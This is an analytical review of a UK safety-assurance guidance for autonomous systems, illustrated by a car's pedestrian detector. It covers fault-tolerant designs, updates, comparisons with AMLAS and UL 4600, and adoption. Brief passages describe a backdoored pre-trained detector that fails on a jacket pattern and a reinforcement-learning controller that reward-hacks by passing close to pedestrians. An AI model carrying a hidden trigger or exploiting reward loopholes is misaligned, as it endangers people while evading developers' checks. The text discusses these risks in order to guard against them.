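Starting from a pre-trained network saves money, but someone may have hidden a backdoor in it. For example, a detector might work perfectly except on people wearing a jacket with a certain pattern. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find this, since testers wouldn't know which pattern to try. The group advises companies to justify using any pre-trained model, obtain it from a trusted source, and make sure that nobody can alter it on the way. Under ARC1-4, the group adds that techniques for detecting and removing backdoors may help, but the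 company still relies heavily on its supplier.

### Designs that tolerate wrong outputs

ARC1-5 requires the architecture to tolerate incorrect outputs. The group argues that if every wrong answer counts as a failure, even the best learned computation probably fails orders of magnitude more often than conventional safety-critical software. The comparison dates from 2022, and models have improved a great deal since, but even small error rates matter when a model is used frequently. A detector that processes ten images a second and is right 99.9% of the time makes a mistake every 100 seconds on average. At 99.999%, it still makes one roughly every three hours.

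The group describes three designs. One adds a validity checker, written as conventional software, that examines each output and reruns the computation if the output looks wrong. Rerunning it on the same image helps only if the computation has a random element; otherwise the input needs a slight adjustment. The design is simple, but the group acknowledges that it is hard to write a checker that protects well without restricting the computation too much. This is even harder for pedestrian detection, because a checker could reject a person six metres tall but couldn't notice a missed pedestrian without being a pedestrian detector itself.

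Another design runs several different computations in parallel and combines their answers, for example by voting. If three detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses about three in 10,000, but if all three miss the same people, the vote still misses one in 100. The group warns that detectors sharing much of their training data may not be diverse enough, and three networks trained on the same eleven wheelchair users could easily miss the same people.

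The remaining design pairs the learned detector with a conventional channel that is always safe but performs poorly. The company might use radar to slow the car whenever anything large is ahead, including harmless objects. A conventionally built switch selects which channel controls the car. This design is the most attractive to an assessor because much of the safety argument can rest on conventional software. However, the switch has to recognise when the learned channel is wrong, which is also the difficulty with the validity checker. The design also needs a simple behaviour that is always safe, which the group's earlier medical scan example lacked.

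The company can combine these designs, but it can't multiply their failure rates together without evidence that they fail for different reasons.

### Updates and online learning

The company will want to improve the detector after the cars are on the road. ARC3-1 requires the company to prevent inappropriate or unauthorised adaptations. An adaptation is inappropriate if it fails to achieve its aim, for instance by making the detector worse. An unauthorised one might come from an attacker, a rogue employee, or a developer who releases an update before the checks are complete.

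The company could catch common failures by setting a minimum performance for each of a fixed set of situations and blocking any update that falls short. Failures in rare situations are harder to catch. An update might detect more pedestrians in daylight but miss more people lying in the road at night, and the company may have too few images of people lying in the road to notice. The group expects a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the company has struck the right balance between such gains and losses. Fault tolerance in the architecture makes this argument easier.

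ARC3-2 covers behaviour before, during and after the change. If the car has two copies of the architecture, one can keep driving while the other is updated. A car with only one copy could wait to update until it is parked and empty, but if it is in constant use, it might go unpatched for a long time. If an update fails, the car can usually return to the previous version. That may be unacceptable if the update was meant to fix a serious flaw, which is another reason for the car to have a safe state.

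In online learning, the detector keeps learning as the car drives. The group considers that the idea of an unauthorised adaptation does not apply here, because the developers have to assure the learning mechanism before release. This seems too generous, since people who could influence what the car sees could also influence what it learns. COM1-1 offers some protection by suggesting that the detector learn only from inputs similar to those it has met before, so that its range expands gradually. But many small expansions can add up to a large one, a risk the group identifies for the stored bounds.

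### Reinforcement learning

The company would be more likely to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial actions and rewards, for the controller that brakes for pedestrians than for the detector. The guidance distinguishes two ways the training can go wrong.

A badly chosen reward falls under COM2-3. If the controller earns points for progress and loses them only for a collision, it may learn to pass within ten centimetres of people. This is reward hacking, in which the algorithm earns the reward through a loophole instead of doing what the developers wanted. A flawed simulator falls under COM1-3. If simulated pedestrians always jump out of the way, the controller may learn never to brake, even with a sensible reward.

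The group suggests training in one simulator and evaluating in another, so that tricks that exploit the first are likely to fail in the second. It concedes that building two simulators is expensive and that comparing their results may be difficult. Two simulators could also share a mistake about how people behave, just as two detectors can share a gap in their data.

A controller that keeps learning on real roads has to avoid dangerous experiments. The group lists several approaches, including limiting the actions it may explore, penalising risk in its training goal, and having it ask for help. The group also cites work that gives the learner a representation of "fear" so that it stays away from situations that previously ended badly.

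### Large pre-trained and generative models

Version 3 discusses pre-trained networks mainly as a starting point for specialised tasks such as image recognition. Under ARC1-2, it mentions a generative network only as a possible tool for recognising unfamiliar inputs. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) abstract for version 4 mentions neither large language models nor generative AI. The SCSC's separate data safety guidance, SCSC-127K, lists more material on both topics as a planned improvement.

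Developers already use such models in safety-critical settings. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, a paper for the club's 2026 symposium, give clinical conversational assistants and real-time explanations of autonomous driving as examples. They argue that the development of general-purpose AI can be too complex for established assurance methods, which depend on a specific context.

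The objectives become harder to meet if the company replaces its pedestrian detector with an outside supplier's general-purpose model that accepts images and answers in text. Under COM1-1, the company should define the source of the training data, which the supplier may not disclose. Under COM1-3, the data should capture the required behaviour, but the supplier trained the model for thousands of other tasks. If the supplier updates the model remotely, the company may lose control of the adaptations that ARC3-1 covers, and after a crash it may be unable to rerun the version that was in use.

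One of version 3's technical assumptions also fails for models that generate text, because they take longer to give longer answers. Under COM2-2, the group says that neural networks generally perform the same computation for every input, so their maximum running time is no harder to establish than that of conventional software. Longer running times are a problem in a car approaching a pedestrian, because the car has little time to wait for an answer.

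The architecture objectives are less affected by a change of model. A radar channel that can slow the car does not depend on how the learned channel works, so the company could keep it with a new model. Explanations are harder to protect with a separate component. If the model's explanation to a passenger is that the car braked for a child, a conventional checker can compare that with the detector's log, but it can't easily confirm that the child was the reason.

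## How well the objectives are supported, and who has used them

In version 3 of the guidance, the Safety Critical Systems Club's working group admits that theory supports the objectives much better than practice does. The theoretical support comes mostly from the group comparing its work with other documents to find topics it had missed. Use on real projects would be better evidence, because it could show whether developers can meet the objectives and whether doing so catches dangerous faults. Adoption by outsiders would show that they find the guidance useful, but not that the resulting systems are safe.

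### The choice of structure

The five projections at the computation level (experience, task, algorithm, software and hardware) come from a 2017 paper by J. M. Faria on failure modes in machine learning. The group considered five other schemes. Rob Ashmore, one of its members, had co-written six software safety principles, and two other members, Catherine Menon and Rob Alexander, had adapted similar principles to ethics. Douthwaite and Kelly had proposed six "viewpoints" on safety-critical AI, such as data and operation. Burton and colleagues had outlined a safety argument for object detection in highly automated cars. The fifth was a Google rubric of 28 tests. Each test earns one point if it is run by hand and another if it is automated, and the final score is the lowest of four category scores.

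The group picked Faria's scheme after discussions at a meeting in York on 17 April 2018, but didn't record why. It then checked the choice by sorting the contents of the other schemes under Faria's five headings. Some of the items left over, such as monitoring a system in use, fitted better at the other two levels. Burton and colleagues also wanted the function to behave uniformly across critical classes of situation, which for a pedestrian detector might mean working as well at night as by day. The group wasn't sure that every computation needs this and left it to each project's requirements.

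Another of Burton's subgoals is that the function should cope with changes in the system around it, such as a camera in a new position. The group includes this subgoal in its summary of Burton's argument but never assigns it to a heading or to the leftovers. The objectives on adaptation may well cover it, but the omission makes the group's check for missing topics less reassuring.

At the platform level, the group again looked at six schemes and adopted none. Four were about road vehicles: Waymo's safety report, twelve safety elements from the US road safety agency, and frameworks from Uber and the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA. The group found some schemes too tied to one kind of platform and others too broad because they also covered ordinary safety engineering, so it wrote its own four projections. None of the six had a heading for interacting items, such as map services. The group added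 one because such items can cause accidents, which suggests it did more than rearrange existing lists.

The group found no obvious scheme to compare with the autonomy architecture level, whose three projections rely heavily on a 2019 paper by Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson. The group bases some confidence in this level on the overall match between its objectives and three other documents, including AMLAS. But Calinescu and Paterson also co-wrote AMLAS, so its agreement with the objectives is not fully independent evidence.

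### Matches with other guidance

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process for assuring machine-learning components, with a pattern for the safety argument at each stage. AMLAS is one of five documents that the working group compared with the whole set of objectives.

| Document | What it is | The group's finding | Main items the group set aside |
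|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS, February 2021 | The University of York's six-stage method for machine-learning components | Objectives suitably cover its topics | How to construct the safety argument |
| UL 4600, draft of October 2019 | A US safety standard for autonomous products | No significant omissions | Structure of the safety case, assessment of conformance |
| Body of Knowledge, April 2019 | York's outline of how to assure and regulate robots and autonomous systems | No significant omissions | Regulations, ethics, acceptance of risk |
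| OECD principles, May 2019 | Five principles on AI adopted by the organisation's member countries | Objectives support most of the principles | The rule of law, legal accountability |
| ALTAI, July 2020 | A self-assessment checklist from an EU expert group | A "reasonably complete" match | Data protection, ethics, jobs, democracy |

AMLAS has 18 objectives, and the group compared 12 of them. The other six require developers to write an assurance argument, in most cases one that explains the trade-offs, assumptions and uncertainties behind their evidence. The group left these out because it does not prescribe the form of an argument. A company that followed only the working group's guidance would therefore know what evidence to collect for its pedestrian detector, but would have to work out for itself how that evidence supports a claim that the detector is safe enough. AMLAS has a narrower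 scope than the group's guidance, since it concentrates on supervised learning that finishes before the system enters use.

The comparison with UL 4600 was out of date when it appeared. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) dates the standard's publication to 2020, but version 3 of the guidance, released in 2022, still used the 2019 draft. The group also worked from section headings, which can hide large differences in content. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes UL 4600 as highly recommending that developers add up the risks of the whole vehicle. If a car has 20 separate hazards that each cause a death once in ten million hours, each might look acceptable alone, but together they cause a death every 500,000 hours. The group matches UL 4600's section on risk to objectives such as PLT1-2, which requires a definition of acceptably safe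 behaviour. A company could write that definition without adding up the vehicle's risks. The group does warn that complying with one document doesn't guarantee compliance with the other.

In its comparison with the Body of Knowledge, the group miscounts the objectives it left out. It says that only the four on software and hardware are missing, but two more, COM1-4 on distribution shift and ARC2-4 on information security, never appear by name. They are covered only by blanket entries such as "All computation-level objectives", which would also cover the software and hardware objectives. The group also treats laws inconsistently. It counts the US agency's element on federal, state and local laws as part of the platform's behavioural specification, but marks the Body of Knowledge's element on rules and regulations as out of scope.

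The comparison with the ALTAI checklist shows most clearly what the objectives don't cover. The group's tables list 68 questions from the checklist and match 47 of them to at least one objective. Most of the other 21 concern things the group deliberately excludes, such as personal data, staff training and the effect on jobs. For a question about whether the developer's definition of fairness is commonly used, the group records only that no objective is directly associated. Some of the matches are loose. One ALTAI question is whether the developer has red-teamed the system, meaning whether people have tried to attack or misuse it. The group matches this to PLT1-4, on faults and foreseeable misuse, which a developer could try to satisfy entirely on paper.

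The OECD principles are too general to test the objectives against. For example, one principle is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, and the working group comments that all of its objectives are arguably relevant to it.

Two older comparisons, which cover only the computation level, are in some ways more convincing. One is with a 1996 list of requirements for a standard on neural networks, and the other is with a 2018 analysis of what ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, lacks for machine learning. Nobody who wrote either source is listed as a contributor to the guidance, and the group says these mappings were not a key part of how it derived the objectives. It matched 12 of the 18 requirements from 1996 and assigned the rest to other levels or to staffing. One match looks like a mistake, though, because it pairs a requirement about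 the network's development model with COM5-1, which is about hardware standards.

### What the comparisons can show

After each comparison, the group was satisfied that it had missed nothing important. The group did the matching itself, and it usually explained an unmatched topic as out of scope or as ordinary engineering. These explanations are often fair, because the group had decided early on to concentrate on autonomy. But an outsider might have disagreed with some of them, and the list of changes in version 3 does not attribute any new or reworded objective to a comparison. All the documents date from 1996 to 2021, so the group was unlikely to learn from them about problems with the general-purpose models that developers have since begun to use.

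At most, the comparisons can reveal a missing topic. The group accepts this for the Body of Knowledge, noting that satisfying an objective may not provide enough evidence for the element it matches. A match also cannot show that a car built to the objectives will be safe. Every document could be right to recommend measuring performance on independent data, and the car could still hit someone because that data had the same gaps as the training data.

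A harder test would be to look for ways a developer could meet an objective and still have an unsafe system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) did this kind of exercise on the safety argument templates for autonomous systems that they wrote for the defence research body Dstl. They collected "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or believe its opposite, and held two workshops in summer 2020 where experts helped find them. The working group could do the same with COM1-3, which covers whether data captures the required behaviour. It could ask experts to describe a data set that passes every suggested check and still produces a dangerous detector, and some of their answers would probably be more useful than another table of matches.

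### Use on projects

There is much less evidence from practice. Version 3 draws on "a number of projects" that had applied version 2, but the Safety Critical Systems Club does not name them, count them or give their industries. Besides the edits to PLT1-2 and PLT1-3, the projects led the group to clarify two terms, "interacting items" and "variant". A variant is a version of an algorithm adapted to, for example, local law or practice. A company that sells its car in Britain and Germany might need two variants of its road-sign classifier and would want to know how much of the evidence for one it can reuse for the other.

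These edits are good evidence that somebody used the objectives seriously. They leave open the more important questions of whether any project met all the objectives, how much work that took, whether an independent reviewer accepted the result, and whether the work uncovered a fault that the developer would otherwise have missed. Teams that found the objectives unworkable may also be missing from this evidence, because they could have dropped the objectives without telling the group.

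The group's publicity adds little evidence. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG)*, a draft leaflet for version 2, calls the guidance "world leading" and says it is already in use for safety cases on "various systems", but doesn't name any of them.

In version 3, the group writes that it does not yet judge the objectives to be "proven through use". Its list of known issues includes a continued reliance on theory and the lack of much guidance on integrating software with other software or with hardware. This gap matters for the pedestrian detector, which might work on a test bench but receive its images late in the car because another program is using the same processor. The group also still finds the relationship between adaptation and algorithms that keep learning in use "somewhat opaque".

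The most serious item on the list is that, in many cases, the group does not know how best to satisfy an objective or demonstrate that a developer has satisfied it. The group wants more practical experience before it advises on this. That makes the objectives considerably less useful to developers. "The algorithm's behaviour is explainable" is a reasonable objective, but a company that has to sign a safety case needs to know what evidence would be enough to show it, and the examples under each objective aren't meant to settle that.

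In 2022 the group claimed only "some confidence" in the objectives, but two years later, by the time it removed the comparisons, it considered confidence in the content established. The Safety Critical Systems Club's abstract for the separate paper mentions no new project, trial or outside review that would explain the change. The later statement may be about coverage, with the group now sure that it has the right topics but not that the objectives work. If so, the 2024 statement doesn't settle any of the issues on the 2022 list.

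No published safety case for a named system that works through the objectives has turned up. This is weak evidence that the objectives have not been used, because companies often keep safety cases confidential, particularly in defence. Other groups have the same problem. Bloomfield and colleagues had not yet applied their templates to a specific vehicle when they published them. Without a published example, new readers of the guidance have no finished safety case to copy and must rely on the group's own account of what the earlier projects learned.

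### Adoption by others

A citation of the guidance shows only that an author knows it exists. A recommendation also sends readers to it, and a requirement would oblige them to follow it.

The clearest recommendation comes from York. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) recommends that readers be aware of complementary guidance and gives two examples, SCSC-153B (version 3) and "UL4000", presumably a slip for UL 4600. The endorsement is mild, because SACE doesn't require awareness of SCSC-153B. For components built with machine learning, the working group's main subject, SACE refers readers to AMLAS instead.

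The endorsement isn't independent, either. Alexander, one of SACE's authors, also contributed to the working group's guidance. Richard Hawkins, the first author of both SACE and AMLAS, is listed as a contributor to version 3, and the name Mike Parsons appears both on that list and among SACE's authors. The reference may also date from SACE's first release in July 2022, when version 3 was current. The July 2026 revision mostly changed the stage on verification and still referred to version 3, although version 4 had been available for more than two years.

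No UK regulator appears to require or recommend the guidance in defence, aviation, rail, shipping, nuclear power, health or road transport, although a specialised document might mention it.

The objectives seem less connected to defence work than might be expected, given that Ashmore works for Dstl. Dstl also paid for the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, which Philippa Ryan co-wrote, and she contributed to the working group's guidance too. Yet the templates name UL 4600 and the British specification PAS 1881 as examples of outcome-based approaches, but not the group's objectives. For the armed forces' ships and boats, the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03 DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* identifies a separate set of defence regulations as applying throughout a vessel's life.

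The only link to the health sector is Shakir Laher of NHS Digital, who contributed to version 3. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that people contributed as individuals and that listing an organisation doesn't mean it agrees with everything in the document. Version 3 also had contributors from a Fraunhofer institute in Germany and from KU Leuven in Belgium, which shows interest outside the UK but not adoption.

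In road transport, HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) advised against a prescriptive approval process for one class of automated vehicle, partly because there was no standardised method of safety assurance. It proposed that developers submit a safety case report to the regulator, which would leave them free to choose their own method. A developer could use the working group's objectives to prepare such a report. But the wording implies that neither these objectives nor anyone else's had become the standard method more than four years after version 1. At least one HORIBA MIRA employee, John Birch, knew the group's work, having contributed to earlier versions of the guidance.

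Other organisations have produced their own documents. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) sets out a structure of claims covering a vehicle from development to decommissioning, and the group's objectives barely address decommissioning. RAIN's *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) covers robots in hazardous environments. The group had hoped that industries would share an approach because their problems are so similar. But a nuclear robotics company and a car maker now have separate documents, and each may find the one written for its own industry easier to defend to a regulator.

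Six bodies, including regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, met in Manchester in September 2024 to discuss how to assure robots early in their development, according to *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025). Such a group could give cross-industry guidance more weight by agreeing to accept it as evidence.

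On its web page, the Safety-Critical Systems Club calls the guidance a first step towards "Recognised Good Practice". British safety inspectors judge whether a company has done enough to reduce a risk partly by comparing its precautions with accepted good practice. If regulators recognised the objectives as good practice, a company that ignored them might have to explain what it had done instead, even though no law named them.
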